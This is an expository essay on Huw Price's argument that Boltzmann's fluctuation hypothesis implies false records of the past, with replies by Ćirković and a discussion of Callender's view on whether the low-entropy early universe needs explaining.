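# Huw Price's objection to Boltzmann's fluctuation explanation of the arrow of time

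## What did Boltzmann's fluctuation hypothesis say?

In the 1890s the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the orderly world around us is a rare accident in an otherwise uniform and lifeless universe. The philosopher Huw Price objects, in *Time's Arrow and Archimedes' Point* (1996), that by Boltzmann's own statistics such an accident would almost certainly produce only the present, including records of a past that never happened. If Price is right, chance cannot explain why the past differs from the future, and physicists still have to ask why the early universe was so orderly.

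The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time* introduces that difference with two everyday cases. Gas from an open flask spreads through a room and does not return to the flask. A hot iron bar and a cold one, pressed together, reach a temperature in between, and nobody sees two lukewarm bars turn into a hot one and a cold one. In the mid-nineteenth century, Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) brought such cases under the second law of thermodynamics, according to which a quantity Clausius named entropy never decreases in an isolated system.

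The thermodynamic arrow of time is the direction in which entropy rises. The mechanics of molecules has no such arrow, because any motion that Newton's laws permit is also permitted in reverse. In *The Thermodynamic Arrow*, Price therefore treats the puzzle as a numerical imbalance. Processes in which entropy rises are everywhere, while the reverse processes, which the laws also permit, are rare or unknown.

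### Counting microstates

Boltzmann's explanation distinguishes between a system's microstate and its macrostate. The microstate of a gas is the exact position and velocity of every particle. Its macrostate is its large-scale condition, such as its temperature and pressure. A great many microstates share the same macrostate.

If a box holds 100 gas molecules and we record only which half each one is in, there are 2^100 possible arrangements, about 1.3 × 10^30, all equally likely. Only one has every molecule on the left, so the chance of finding the gas that way is 2^-100, about 8 × 10^-31. About 10^29 arrangements have exactly fifty molecules on each side, and roughly 96 per cent of all arrangements have between forty and sixty on the left. The gas spreads out without any force pushing it, because far more arrangements are spread out than bunched up. Boltzmann made the same point with dice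 in 1896, in his reply to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's critique, *On a Theorem of Dynamics and the Mechanical Theory of Heat*. In 6,000 throws a player expects about 1,000 of each number, although any particular mixed sequence is exactly as improbable as 6,000 ones in a row.

Boltzmann tied entropy to this kind of count in a paper of 1877, which Sharp and Matschinsky (2015), in *Translation of Ludwig Boltzmann's Paper*, put into English. The formula now reads

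S = k log W,

where W is the number of microstates that realise a macrostate, log is the natural logarithm and k is a constant that bears Boltzmann's name. In the box of 100 molecules, "all on the left" has W = 1 and so S = 0, while the even split has W of about 10^29 and S of about 67k. Because entropy is a logarithm, a modest difference in entropy stands for an enormous difference in numbers.

Real positions and velocities vary continuously, so microstates can't simply be counted. Physicists instead treat each microstate as a point in an abstract space with six dimensions for every particle, and W is the volume of the region that a macrostate occupies. Price calls this way of weighting microstates the Boltzmann measure. For a gas of some 10^23 particles, equilibrium, the macrostate with the highest entropy, takes up almost the whole space, and an isolated system spends nearly all its time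 there.

### The reversibility objection

In 1872, before he adopted a statistical explanation, Boltzmann put forward the H-theorem, a supposed proof that collisions between molecules must drive a gas towards equilibrium. (H is a quantity that is high when entropy is low.) His Vienna colleague Josef Loschmidt saw that the proof fails because the laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse. If a gas has spread out and the velocity of every molecule is then reversed, the gas retraces its path and bunches up again. The laws permit this reversed state as readily as the original, so for every microstate from which entropy rises, there is another from which it falls.

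Boltzmann answered by comparing numbers of starting states. He wrote in 1877 that one cannot prove that every starting state leads to a uniform gas, only that infinitely many more of them do than do not (quoted in English in teaching notes from NYU). He was still defending this answer against Edward Culverwell in 1895, in a letter to *Nature* included in his collected papers, *Wissenschaftliche Abhandlungen* (1909). He remarked that, by Culverwell's reasoning, mixed oxygen and nitrogen would be as likely to separate as the pure gases are to mix.

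This explains why entropy rises towards the future, but it applies just as well to the past. A toy model of the box, due to Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest, makes the symmetry exact. At each tick of a clock, one of the 100 molecules, chosen at random, changes sides. Suppose that 70 are on the left now. There is a 70 per cent chance that the next molecule to move comes from the left, which makes the split 69 to 31, a step towards equilibrium, and a 30 per cent chance that it comes from the right, which makes the split 71 to 29.

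If the box has been running undisturbed for a very long time, the odds for the split one tick ago are the same as for the split one tick from now. There are 70/31 times as many arrangements with 69 on the left as with 70, and each of them had a 31 per cent chance of leading to the present split. Multiplying the two figures again gives 70 per cent. Somebody who knows only the present split and the statistics should therefore infer that entropy was probably higher a moment ago, just as it will probably be higher a moment from now.

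Applied to a half-melted ice cube in a cup of coffee, the same statistics correctly predict that the cube will melt. They also imply an absurd past, in which the cube formed by itself out of lukewarm coffee. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, statistical mechanics seems to yield a prediction that is simply false.

The usual solution is to add a low-entropy condition at one end of the history. Price's example is a gas that occupies a small corner of its container at some initial time. Among the microstates that satisfy this condition, the Boltzmann measure gives almost all the weight to those from which the gas disperses afterwards. The measure is symmetric in time, and the asymmetry comes entirely from the low-entropy condition at the start.

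For the universe at large, that condition is the low-entropy past: entropy was far lower in the early universe than it is now. Callender (1998), in *The View from No-when*, a long review of Price's book, credits Price with drawing the important moral. Equilibrium is the natural condition of matter, so the rise of entropy is no mystery. The surprise is that entropy was ever low enough to rise. (Callender doubts that this surprise calls for an explanation, but he accepts that it is where the question lies.)

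### Dips in a universe at equilibrium

Boltzmann ended his 1895 letter with an answer to that surprise, which he credited to "my old assistant, Dr. Schuetz". He asked the reader to assume that the whole universe is in equilibrium and stays there forever. Such a universe still has fluctuations, which are chance drops in entropy followed by a return to equilibrium. The fluctuation hypothesis is that our region of the universe is one of these fluctuations.

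The first of the argument's three steps concerns the size of the universe. The further a state is from equilibrium, the less likely any given region is to be in it, but the number of regions can be as large as we like. For example, the molecules in a box of 100 are very unlikely to all be on the left at once, but among 10^31 such boxes, we should expect this in about eight. Boltzmann argued that, in the same way, some region of a large enough universe is probably in the state in which we find our world, however improbable that state is for any one region. He anticipated the objection that our world is too far from equilibrium for this to be credible. He granted that we cannot picture so small a probability, but replied that we also cannot picture how small a part of the universe our world may be. In 1897 he supposed that the universe is vast in duration as well.

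In a plot of entropy against time for one region of this universe, the line stays almost level, close to its maximum, with constant small fluctuations. At immense intervals it dips and climbs back, and deep dips are far rarer than shallow ones. Boltzmann plotted H instead of entropy, so his "H-curve" is the same graph upside down, with rare peaks instead of dips.

Boltzmann used a lottery to build a version of the H-curve in a paper dated Christmas 1897, which Shim (2025) translates in *A commented translation of Boltzmann's work, "Ueber die sogenannte H-Curve"*. Balls are drawn from an urn that holds equal numbers of black and white, and each ball is put back before the next draw. The curve plots how far the share of white balls departs from one half in each run of n consecutive draws. When n is large, the curve stays close to zero almost everywhere. A run of n black balls produces a hump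 of the greatest possible height. Such a run occurs about once in 2^n draws, or roughly once in 10^30 when n = 100. The curve falls from the top of the hump at the same average slope on either side, because reversing the order of the draws does not change the odds.

The waiting times for a real gas are far longer than this. Zermelo had objected in 1896 that, by a theorem of Henri Poincaré, a confined mechanical system must eventually return arbitrarily close to its initial state, so its entropy cannot rise permanently. Boltzmann accepted the theorem and estimated how long the return would take for a cubic centimetre of air, which he took to hold about 10^18 molecules. The number of seconds has many times 10^18 digits. For comparison, he imagined that every visible star had as many inhabited planets as the sun has planets, that each was as populous as the earth, and that every inhabitant lived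 for 10^18 years. The total number of seconds in all those lives would have fewer than fifty digits. Recurrence therefore did not threaten the second law in any laboratory. In a universe with unlimited time, recurrence also means that fluctuations keep occurring. Boltzmann wrote in 1895 that as our world sinks back to equilibrium, some other world may depart from it just as far.

### Why we are in a dip, and why we face uphill

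In Boltzmann's hypothesis, a vast universe contains some regions like ours, but nearly all of space and time is at equilibrium. The second step of the hypothesis explains why we are in one of those regions. Boltzmann wrote that the summits of the H-curve, which are the dips in the entropy curve, would be "the worlds where visible motion and life exist". Living things need differences of temperature or concentration, and at equilibrium there are none. Observers can therefore exist only in the dips, so it is no surprise that they find themselves there. Philosophers now use the term anthropic selection for this kind of restriction, in which we can observe only the places and times where observers can exist. Boltzmann gave the idea a single sentence, and later writers, including Price, worked out most of the details.

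Every dip has two sides, though, and entropy falls on one of them, so the hypothesis must explain why we are on the side where it rises. In his second reply to Zermelo, in 1897, Boltzmann answers that the two sides do not differ. In the universe as a whole, neither direction of time is privileged, just as space has no absolute up or down. People at a given place on the earth call the direction towards its centre "down". Likewise, a creature anywhere in a fluctuation will call the direction of less probable states "the past" and the opposite direction "the future". Creatures on the other side of the dip therefore call our past their future, and they are as correct as we are in saying that entropy rises.

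This idea about the words "past" and "future" does not depend on fluctuations. Boltzmann repeated it at the end of the lottery paper, saying that a person in a world running backwards would perceive nothing different from what we do and would only swap the two names. Price (2010), in *Time's Arrow and Eddington's Challenge*, accepts this idea but rejects the fluctuation hypothesis. He compares the thermodynamic arrow to a long, symmetrical room in which all the chairs face the same end, where only the way the chairs face needs explaining.

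The comparison also shows why the fluctuation hypothesis was attractive. If the room is far longer than anyone had thought, with as many clusters of chairs facing one end as the other, the puzzle about the chairs disappears too. Price sorts explanations of the arrow by how many asymmetries in time they require. Some physicists look for a process that pushes entropy up, such as molecular collisions or outside disturbances. Their explanations require two asymmetries, the process and a low-entropy past, because entropy that starts at its maximum cannot rise. Boltzmann's statistical account requires only the low-entropy past. The fluctuation hypothesis requires neither, because entropy falls as often as it rises over the whole of time, which leaves the universe as a whole with no arrow to explain. Boltzmann saw this advantage. The hypothesis seemed to him the only way to conceive of the second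 law, and of the running-down of each separate world, without a one-way change of the entire universe from a definite beginning to a final end.

Boltzmann also foresaw the objection that having so many dead regions for so few living ones would be wasteful. He rejected it, writing that he remembered too well a person who would not believe that the sun is 20 million (German) miles away because so much empty space would be silly.

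### Boltzmann's other option

Boltzmann never committed himself to the fluctuation hypothesis alone. In his first reply to Zermelo, he wrote that an answer to why the bodies around us are in such an improbable state "cannot be given". His second reply, from December 1896, opens with what he called Assumption A, that the universe, or at least a very large part of it around us, began in a very improbable state and is still in one. He admitted that this was unprovable, and added that nobody would ask him to explain the ultimate principle of explanation. Later in the paper he offered a choice between two pictures. Either the entire universe is now in a very improbable state, or it is at equilibrium and our world is a fluctuation. He said that whether to indulge in such speculation was a matter of taste.

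Readers disagree about whether Boltzmann preferred the fluctuation hypothesis or a special low-entropy beginning. Ćirković, in *Anthropic Fluctuations vs. Weak Anthropic Principle*, considers the low-entropy beginning Boltzmann's primary option and the fluctuation secondary, and notes that Boltzmann credited the fluctuation idea to his assistant. Chen, in *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability*, finds the low-entropy beginning in Boltzmann's 1898 work but thinks Boltzmann "ultimately seems to favor" the fluctuation hypothesis.

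Boltzmann's papers support both pictures. In his second reply to Zermelo, he put Assumption A first but defended the fluctuation picture at much greater length. A year later, in the lottery paper, he explained the behaviour of real bodies by an ordered initial state of the world and did not mention fluctuations as an alternative. Assumption A is true on either picture because it covers "at least" a large region around us. A region that began in an improbable state might belong to a universe that began in one, or it might be returning from a deep fluctuation. Boltzmann could therefore defend the second law with Assumption A without choosing between the two pictures and, judging by these papers, he did.

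## Why does Price think small fluctuations defeat the hypothesis?

Price accepts Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability, and argues that it counts against the fluctuation hypothesis. A dip in entropy that includes a real history is much deeper than a dip that includes only the present, and deeper dips are exponentially rarer. Step by step, the argument is this:

1. In a universe at equilibrium, the probability that a region has entropy S is proportional to exp((S − S_eq)/k), where S_eq is the region's entropy at equilibrium.
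2. Our region is now in a macrostate with entropy S_now, well below S_eq.
3. If the past that our records describe really happened, the region's entropy was once S_past, which is far lower than S_now.
4. A fluctuation that includes both the present macrostate and that past must therefore reach S_past, while a fluctuation that includes only the present macrostate can turn back at S_now.
5. So, among fluctuations that include the present macrostate, those that turn back there outnumber those with the recorded past by a factor of about exp((S_now − S_past)/k).
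6. If the fluctuation hypothesis is true, then, the recorded past almost certainly never happened.

The first premise comes from rearranging Boltzmann's formula, S = k log W, as W = exp(S/k). Over a very long period, the time a region spends in each macrostate is proportional to W. The physicist Sean Carroll (2017) gives the same rule in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*. In units where k = 1, the probability that entropy drops by ΔS is proportional to e^−ΔS.

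Suppose that, in units of k, entropy is 1,000 at equilibrium, 900 now and 800 in the supposed past. Relative to equilibrium, a dip to 900 has a probability of e^−100, or about 3.7 × 10^−44. A dip to 800 has a probability of e^−200, or about 1.4 × 10^−87. A dip whose lowest point is the present is therefore e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as probable as one that reached 800 in the past.

Real differences in entropy are much larger. When one gram of ice melts in a room at 20 °C, total entropy rises by about 6 × 10^21 k. A fluctuation that includes a past in which that gram was still frozen, with everything else the same, is less probable by a factor of exp(6 × 10^21).

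### Why anthropic selection does not help

Boltzmann's hypothesis already allows for small fluctuations being more common than large ones, because most small ones contain no observers to notice them. But Price compares only fluctuations that contain our present macrostate, with the same people, libraries and galaxies. All of these contain observers, so anthropic selection cannot favour the ones with a real past.

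In a passage from his 1996 book that Ćirković quotes, Price compares fluctuations that create the very low-entropy conditions from which we take our world to have evolved with fluctuations that create our world "from scratch with its current macroscopic configuration". He says the second kind is overwhelmingly more probable, and that this follows simply from how Boltzmann defined entropy.

Counting microstates confirms this. In the example above, about e^900 microstates realise the present macrostate and about e^800 realise the past one. Under the laws of mechanics, each earlier microstate evolves into exactly one later microstate, so at most e^800 of the present e^900 can have come from the past macrostate. (For continuous positions and velocities, Liouville's theorem gives the same limit, because it says that mechanical motion preserves volume in the space of microstates.) So at most one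 in e^100 of the microstates that match the present came from that past macrostate. The rest had some other past, and nearly all of them came from higher entropy.

If the Ehrenfests' box of 100 molecules again has 70 on the left now, the chance that 80 or more were on the left at some moment since the last even split is only about 1 in 35,000.

### False records

Price thinks that Boltzmann and Zermelo understood part of this in the 1890s. They seem to have recognized that a past of even lower entropy makes our region more improbable than it needs to be, but they don't seem to have realized what follows for historical evidence.

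In *The Thermodynamic Arrow* (2004), Price imagines a universe so vast that many separate fluctuations contain everything we see around us, including the complete works of Shakespeare in all their modern editions. In a randomly chosen fluctuation, these texts are vastly more likely to have come together by chance recently than to have been written by Shakespeare four hundred years earlier, because entropy was much lower in the sixteenth century than it is now. The same reasoning applies to every other record and memory.

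Boltzmann's picture has no objective direction of time, so Price also tells the story backwards, from what we call the future to what we call the past. Our bodies and our copies of Shakespeare's plays then have to assemble themselves out of the dust into which they will decay. That is extremely improbable, but our existence shows that it happens. Getting back to a sixteenth century with Shakespeare in it requires many more such near-miracles, because the several billion people who lived in between must also assemble themselves out of dust.

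The German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had drawn this conclusion in 1939. He observed that a document, which is an improbable arrangement of matter, can serve as evidence of the past only if an even less probable state came before it. But on the fluctuation hypothesis, the present is most probably the point of lowest entropy, so "the past, which we infer from the available documents, is an illusion".

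If entropy is at its lowest now, Boltzmann's account of past and future also fails. He said that a creature calls the direction of less probable states the past, but entropy would rise in both directions from the present, so neither direction would lead to less probable states. Only the false records would make one direction seem like the past.

A defender of the hypothesis might try to save part of history by placing the bottom of the dip before the origin of life but long after the supposed early universe. This compromise is statistically unfavourable, because every step back to lower entropy makes the fluctuation exponentially rarer. Ćirković raised another difficulty in 2001, that genuine evidence of biological evolution would have to join smoothly on to false evidence about the cosmos, which seems improbable.

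### Order where nobody has looked

Von Weizsäcker also noticed that, if the hypothesis is true, astronomers who look further into space should find matter at equilibrium. This is because the most probable fluctuation that contains the order we already know about contains no further order. But as Price points out, astronomers can now see far more of the universe than they could in Boltzmann's day, and entropy seems to be low all the way out.

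The physicist Richard Feynman made this argument in *The Character of Physical Law* (1965), where he called the fluctuation theory "ridiculous". He compared the world to a tank in which blue and clear water have mixed. If the molecules in one small part of the tank happen to separate, the rest of the water is most likely still mixed. Feynman wrote that "there is no use borrowing too much" from the odds, meaning that a larger fluctuation than the observations require is less likely.

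Feynman applied the argument to history as well as astronomy. Historians expect an unopened book to give the same date for the French Revolution as those they have read. Geologists who have found certain bones expect to find similar ones if they dig again. If the world were a fluctuation, these predictions should fail, because the order should stop where people have already looked. They keep succeeding, so Feynman concluded that the universe was more ordered in the past than it is now.

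Price takes the whole present state of our region as given, including the unopened books and unseen galaxies, and asks what came before it. Feynman takes only what people have already observed as given, and asks what the rest of the present is like. Feynman's version has the advantage that anyone can test it by opening an unopened book.

In a lecture that *Nature* published in 1931, the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington assumed even less, only that the universe contains mathematical physicists. He argued that at any given date, such a universe is almost certain to be as disordered as it can be while still containing them. As Carroll explains, anthropic selection requires observers but not a whole galaxy around them. (The extreme case, which later writers introduced, is the Boltzmann brain, an observer that a fluctuation produces directly, with memories of events that never happened.) Eddington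 inferred that the order of the world cannot be due to chance. He wrote that physicists have to admit some "anti-chance", and that the best they can do is to "sweep it up into a heap at the beginning of time".

In 2004 Price wrote that von Weizsäcker was the first author he knew of to make the point about records in print. Carroll traced this family of arguments back to Eddington in a blog post, *Richard Feynman on Boltzmann Brains* (2008). In 2010 Price also gave Eddington priority, by several years, and called von Weizsäcker "one of the first". But the Eddington sentences that Price quotes are only about how disordered the universe should be, and it was von Weizsäcker who explicitly claimed that documents would mislead us.

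### Ćirković's defence of Boltzmann

Ćirković, in *The Thermodynamical Arrow of Time* (2003), argues that critics have dismissed the fluctuation hypothesis too soon. He concedes that Boltzmann's original version is indefensible today, because our universe is far younger than the time a large fluctuation would take. He asks whether the classic objections would defeat the hypothesis even without that evidence. He separates the objection about size, which he names after Feynman, from the objection about false records, which he names after von Weizsäcker.

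Ćirković replies to Feynman that nobody knows how large an ordered region life requires. He imagines the chain of events that led to intelligent observers and assigns to each event the smallest volume of space in which it can occur. Feynman's argument depends on all these volumes being much smaller than the observable universe. This is false if even one necessary event, such as the formation of cosmic structure, requires a volume of about that size. The origin of life might also require a great deal of space. If the necessary molecules have only a 10^−3000 chance of assembling in any one place, a warm pond on a single planet is far too small.

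That would be a good reply if life could arise only in the ordinary way, but in Boltzmann's universe a fluctuation can also assemble the molecules directly. A chance of 10^−3000 corresponds to an entropy difference of only about 6,900 k, far less than the 6 × 10^21 k of the melting gram of ice. A fluctuation that contains one pond and an enormous stroke of luck is therefore much more probable than one with enough ponds to make the luck unnecessary. The same holds for galaxies, since a fluctuation can produce an organism without first producing a galaxy.

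Ćirković and Milošević-Zdjelar, in *Three's a Crowd* (2004), offer a reply that avoids this problem by appealing to inflation, the theory that the very early universe expanded extremely fast. Inflation may make small regions of low entropy impossible or very improbable, so that most universes have either very high or very low entropy throughout. This would answer Feynman, but Ćirković and Milošević-Zdjelar acknowledge that it also changes Boltzmann's theory, because it rules out events that his statistics allow.

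Price compares two kinds of fluctuation that are both as large as the region we observe and differ only in their past, so none of these points about size affects his comparison.

Ćirković's reply about false records bears directly on Price's objection. He asks how we know that false evidence requires a smaller drop in entropy than the real events, and he thinks the critics offer only intuition. False records would have to agree with one another in great detail, and nobody has worked out how large a drop in entropy that agreement would require. He also cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who argued in 1996 that the algorithmic information in the entire universe, roughly the length of its shortest complete description, may be very small, in which case the whole could be simpler than its parts.

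This reply does not address the comparison at a fixed macrostate. The records are the same physical objects in both kinds of fluctuation and agree with one another equally well, so the improbability of that agreement cancels out. Only the difference between present and past entropy remains, and it is large if history really happened, because entropy has been rising ever since. The appeal to Tegmark also replaces the volume of a macrostate with the length of a description, which is a different quantity. Ćirković sets out to accept the Boltzmann measure "at its face value", and on that measure Price's ratio is still correct.

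The reply would be stronger if our evidence included microscopic detail. Somebody who knew the exact position and velocity of every particle could calculate the past from the laws of mechanics, without statistics. But books, fossils and telescope images provide nothing close to that much detail, so our evidence is compatible with more than one past, as Price's argument requires.

Ćirković also argues that false records do not make the hypothesis incoherent. Boltzmann and Schuetz started from the idea that high entropy is the normal condition of matter and did not rely on any particular evidence about the past, so discovering that such evidence is false cannot refute them. Ćirković is right that the hypothesis contains no contradiction, and a universe full of misleading records is possible. But Boltzmann's reasons for believing in molecules and their statistics came from experiments he knew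 about only through records and memories, so his reasons are unreliable if those records are.

Ćirković's last complaint is that Price applies a double standard. In discussing cosmologies where entropy falls again at the far end of time, Price sets von Weizsäcker's sceptical problem aside in a footnote. Ćirković asks how Price can ignore the problem there and use it against Boltzmann. He admits that this complaint is not a counter-argument, and it does not make real histories more probable in a universe of fluctuations. But it raises the question of whether the sceptical problem also threatens Price's own belief in a low-entropy past.

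Ćirković also notes that Feynman's and von Weizsäcker's objections conflict. Feynman's argument relies on what we know about the size of the universe and the needs of living things, and we cannot trust that knowledge if von Weizsäcker is right. But a critic does not have to use both objections at once. If our records are reliable, the order we keep finding counts against the hypothesis, as Feynman said, and if they are unreliable, von Weizsäcker's conclusion is correct.

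### A fluctuation among many universes

Ćirković's own proposal combines Boltzmann's idea with the multiverse, a vast collection of separate cosmic domains, including our universe. Entropy is high almost everywhere in the multiverse. Our domain is a rare exception, and we find ourselves in it because observers need a difference in entropy between past and future to function. The multiverse as a whole has no arrow of time.

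To estimate how many domains this requires, Ćirković uses the formula

N_min ~ exp(S_max − S_0),

in units where k = 1. Here S_max is the entropy that the matter in our domain would have at equilibrium, and S_0 is the domain's present entropy. Following the physicist Roger Penrose, he takes S_max from the formula for the entropy of a black hole, which gives about 1.9 × 10^121. S_0 is at most about 10^90, too small to make a visible difference. The multiverse must therefore contain at least exp(1.9 × 10^121) domains. If it contains infinitely many, as Ćirković allows, then a domain like ours is no surprise.

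Price's problem returns, however, if the domains' states are random, with probabilities given by the Boltzmann measure. The formula uses the present entropy S_0, so it gives the number of domains needed to find one in a state like our present one, whatever its past. Finding one that also had a past of entropy S_past requires exp(S_0 − S_past) times as many. Most domains that look like ours now would therefore have false records, however many domains there are.

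The proposal avoids this problem if chance determines only how each domain begins. In 1977 the astronomer Clutton-Brock worked out a version in which the initial entropy per baryon (a proton or neutron) varies from world to world, and complex structures can form only within a fairly narrow range of values. Observers in such a world would have a real past, going back to an unusual beginning. In 2001 Ćirković himself wrote that a multiverse in which selection works on initial conditions would vindicate our observations of the universe, but would arguably be closer to Boltzmann's other option, the special low-entropy beginning, than to the fluctuation hypothesis.

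## Does the low-entropy past need an explanation?

If our region were a chance fluctuation, physicists would not have to explain why entropy was low in the past. Price rejects the fluctuation hypothesis with his argument about false records, and concludes that the thermodynamic arrow is now a puzzle for cosmology. The philosopher Craig Callender, however, doubts that the low-entropy past requires any explanation.

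### One asymmetry or two

Some physicists would say that Price has left out half the problem. On what he calls the two-asymmetry view, physicists must also find something that drives entropy up. Candidates include the collisions of the H-theorem and random disturbance from outside the system, which the English barrister Samuel Burbury proposed in the 1890s. A more recent candidate is the GRW theory (named after Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber), a version of quantum mechanics in which quantum states collapse at random moments. Any such mechanism must work differently in the two directions of time. If it drove entropy up in both directions, entropy could not fall in either, and so would stay constant.

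Price prefers the one-asymmetry view, which needs only the low-entropy past, because he thinks a mechanism driving entropy up would be redundant. If collisions make a gas leave an open bottle, then without them the gas would have stayed inside, or at least left at a different rate. But by the Boltzmann measure, the gas would leave anyway from almost all of its possible starting microstates. The two-asymmetry view therefore requires the universe to have started in one of the rare microstates from which entropy would not rise without such a mechanism, and Price sees no reason to believe that it did.

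This argument is weaker against GRW than against collisions. Physicists have a separate reason to propose the random collapses, which is to explain why quantum measurements have definite results. In *Measures, Explanations and the Past*, Callender (2004) also notes the philosopher David Albert's claim that the collapses would make entropy likely to rise from every initial microstate, which would remove the need to assume a typical one. But GRW still does not answer Price's question, because entropy can rise only if it starts low.

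### A smooth beginning

Cosmologists have made the question more specific than it was in Boltzmann's day. About 100,000 years after the big bang, matter was spread very evenly through space. According to Price, this smoothness is the only anomaly needed to explain all the low entropy we know of. Gravity later pulled the matter together into galaxies and stars, including the sun, on which most familiar irreversible processes depend.

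Smoothness means low entropy in the universe at large because of gravity. A gas that fills its box evenly is at equilibrium, but the gravity between its molecules is negligible. Across the universe, gravity makes an even distribution unstable, because any slightly denser patch attracts more matter. As the matter falls together, it speeds up and heats up. The positions of the particles become more orderly, but their velocities become so much more disorderly that the total number of microstates rises. Callender compares this to oil and water, which settle into neat layers as their entropy increases.

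The process goes furthest in black holes, which Roger Penrose used to estimate how improbable the smooth beginning was. If all the matter in the observable universe formed one black hole, its entropy would be about 10^123 k. The entropy of the early universe was negligible by comparison, so by Boltzmann's formula the chance of such a beginning was about 1 in 10^(10^123). Written out, 10^(10^123) has 10^123 zeros, far more than the number of protons and neutrons in the observable universe, which is about 10^80.

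Callender has reservations about this figure because Penrose's formula gives the Bekenstein–Hawking entropy, which physicists calculate from the area of a black hole's horizon, rather than the Boltzmann entropy, which comes from counting microstates. He also doubts another calculation, which makes the initial state infinitely improbable. But he doesn't think these doubts remove the puzzle. If entropy has risen for 15 billion years because more probable states keep replacing less probable ones, the first state must have been extremely improbable, whatever the exact number.

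For the same reason, Callender finds little help in Sheldon Goldstein's suggestion that an even distribution is the most natural way for matter to start and merely happens to have low entropy. Boltzmann's explanation fails unless the initial state is improbable by the measure of whichever kind of entropy explains the arrow of time.

### The same facts in reverse

In 2002, Price gave his main argument for seeking an explanation. Suppose physicists had discovered that the universe is collapsing towards a big crunch fifteen billion years from now. Gravity ought to pull the matter into black holes on the way, but the forces balance so delicately that the matter will end up almost perfectly smooth. A single molecule out of place would prevent this. In a passage that Callender quotes, Price asks "what conceivable discovery ever would" call for explanation if this one did not. He adds that physicists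 have in fact discovered it, because the collapsing universe is our own with the labels "past" and "future" swapped.

The laws of mechanics give no reason to prefer one description to the other. So anyone who demands an explanation for a smooth end but not for a smooth beginning applies a temporal double standard, unless they can say what is special about beginnings. Price warns that anyone who demands neither explanation comes close to "global explanatory nihilism", the view that the answer to every "why?" is that things had to be some way.

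Price had already accused cosmologists of this mistake in *Cosmology, Time's Arrow, and That Old Double Standard* (1993). Carroll took up the point in his *Arrow of Time FAQ* (2007), where he calls human beings "terrible temporal chauvinists". He argues that if a set of initial conditions is natural, the same conditions should be equally natural as final conditions.

### Explanations that work at both ends

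Price's rule also limits what can count as an explanation. Suppose that entropy was low at the big bang because the universe was small. If the universe recollapses, it will be small again, so entropy should be low at the big crunch too. The cosmologist Thomas Gold suggested such a universe in the 1960s. In a Gold universe, entropy rises until the universe reaches its greatest size and then falls. Callender finds a general dilemma in Price's 1996 book: time-symmetric physics must either make entropy low at both ends of time, which leaves no overall arrow of time, or fail to explain why entropy is low at one end.

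Critics object that matter in a collapsing Gold universe would need incredible coordination to avoid forming black holes. Price replies that the big bang, described in reverse, already involves the same coordination.

Observation might offer a fairer test. Light can cross most of space without hitting anything, so light linked to stars at the far end should be present now. In 1996 the physicist David Craig calculated that the background light from beyond our galaxy would then be at least twice what past galaxies account for, and argued that measurements make this unlikely. Callender considers the result premature because Craig seems to assume the two ends are in nearly the same state, when both need only have low entropy. Price doubts that ordinary instruments could detect the light, because its absorption would look to us like emission. A black plate in a telescope should instead cool just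 before an astronomer points it at a region where entropy is falling.

The evidence suggests that our universe will never recollapse. Price thinks we should still ask what would happen in a universe that did, because a good explanation of the smooth beginning should also cover that case. Smaller collapses, such as a galaxy falling into a black hole, raise the same question. He therefore recommends some scepticism about the second law. Boltzmann's statistical argument that entropy will keep rising assumes that no low-entropy condition lies in the future, so it cannot show that there is none.

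The dilemma assumes that the laws of physics are symmetric in time. Particles called neutral K mesons are a known exception, but Price argues that they cannot be the source of the arrow. Their asymmetry reverses when antimatter replaces matter, so if it produced the arrow, stars in an antimatter galaxy would have to run backwards.

Penrose proposed a new law that is explicitly asymmetric in time. It requires the Weyl curvature, which is small when spacetime is smooth, to vanish at the big bang but not at a big crunch or in a black hole. Price suggested a symmetric version, in which the Weyl curvature vanishes in all three cases. This version makes a riskier prediction, that black holes we meet in the future will be associated with low entropy and with processes that seem to run backwards.

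Callender asks why a new law has to be symmetric. Price defends the preference for symmetric theories, other things being equal, as part of the general preference for simplicity. Callender replies that the simplest theory might be asymmetric. He seems right that an asymmetric law would avoid the dilemma, since a law that distinguishes past from future would justify treating them differently.

Stephen Hawking proposed an explanation of the low-entropy past that keeps the laws symmetric in time. In his work with James Hartle, one equation describes a set of possible universes. Entropy rises from one end of each universe to the other, but equally many universes run in each direction. (Hawking had first thought that entropy would fall as the universe contracted, which he later called his "greatest mistake".) Price compares the idea to a factory that makes equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed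 corkscrews, so that its output as a whole is symmetric even though each corkscrew is not.

Callender thinks the corkscrew comparison fails. A left-handed corkscrew differs from a right-handed one, but if time has no built-in direction, a universe that runs from low entropy to high is the same as one that runs from high to low. He adds that Hawking's equation is symmetric with respect to one definition of time, while its solutions are asymmetric with respect to another. He also says that nobody has linked Hawking's entropy precisely to Boltzmann's.

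These are good reasons to doubt that Hawking solved the problem, but they don't restore the dilemma. A law could require low entropy at exactly one end of time without specifying which. That law would be symmetric, and every universe that obeyed it would have an arrow. But physicists would still need to explain why low entropy at one end should rule it out at the other.

Another possibility is that the big bang was not the beginning. In "bouncing" models, an earlier universe contracts and then expands again as ours. Carroll's *Arrow of Time FAQ* points out that the past and future can be alike in such models, but entropy still tends to be inexplicably low at the bounce. In 2004 Carroll and Jennifer Chen proposed a model without this low point. Fluctuations in a large, high-entropy parent universe occasionally create "baby universes", which begin with low entropy. Entropy has no upper limit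 in the model, and baby universes form in both directions of time, so the model as a whole has no arrow of time.

This model resembles Boltzmann's hypothesis, and it avoids Price's objection only if a fluctuation is more likely to start a baby universe than to produce our present surroundings directly. In *Calling for Explanation*, the philosophers Shenker and Baras worry instead that the model replaces one unexplained boundary condition with another, the high-entropy state of the parent universe. By Price's standards that would still be progress, because he regards high entropy as the default.

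### Callender's case against seeking an explanation

In *There is no Puzzle about the Low-Entropy Past*, Callender grants that the beginning of the universe was astonishing. In his example, a demon tells you that all 49 of the world's Imperial Fabergé eggs will be in your sock drawer at the last moment of time. You throw the eggs away, but birds and gusts of wind keep bringing them back. The Past Hypothesis, the postulate that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy, requires coincidences even less likely than these. But Callender suggests that the strange final state would explain the eggs' movements, and he thinks the Past Hypothesis can likewise explain thermodynamics without having an explanation of its own.

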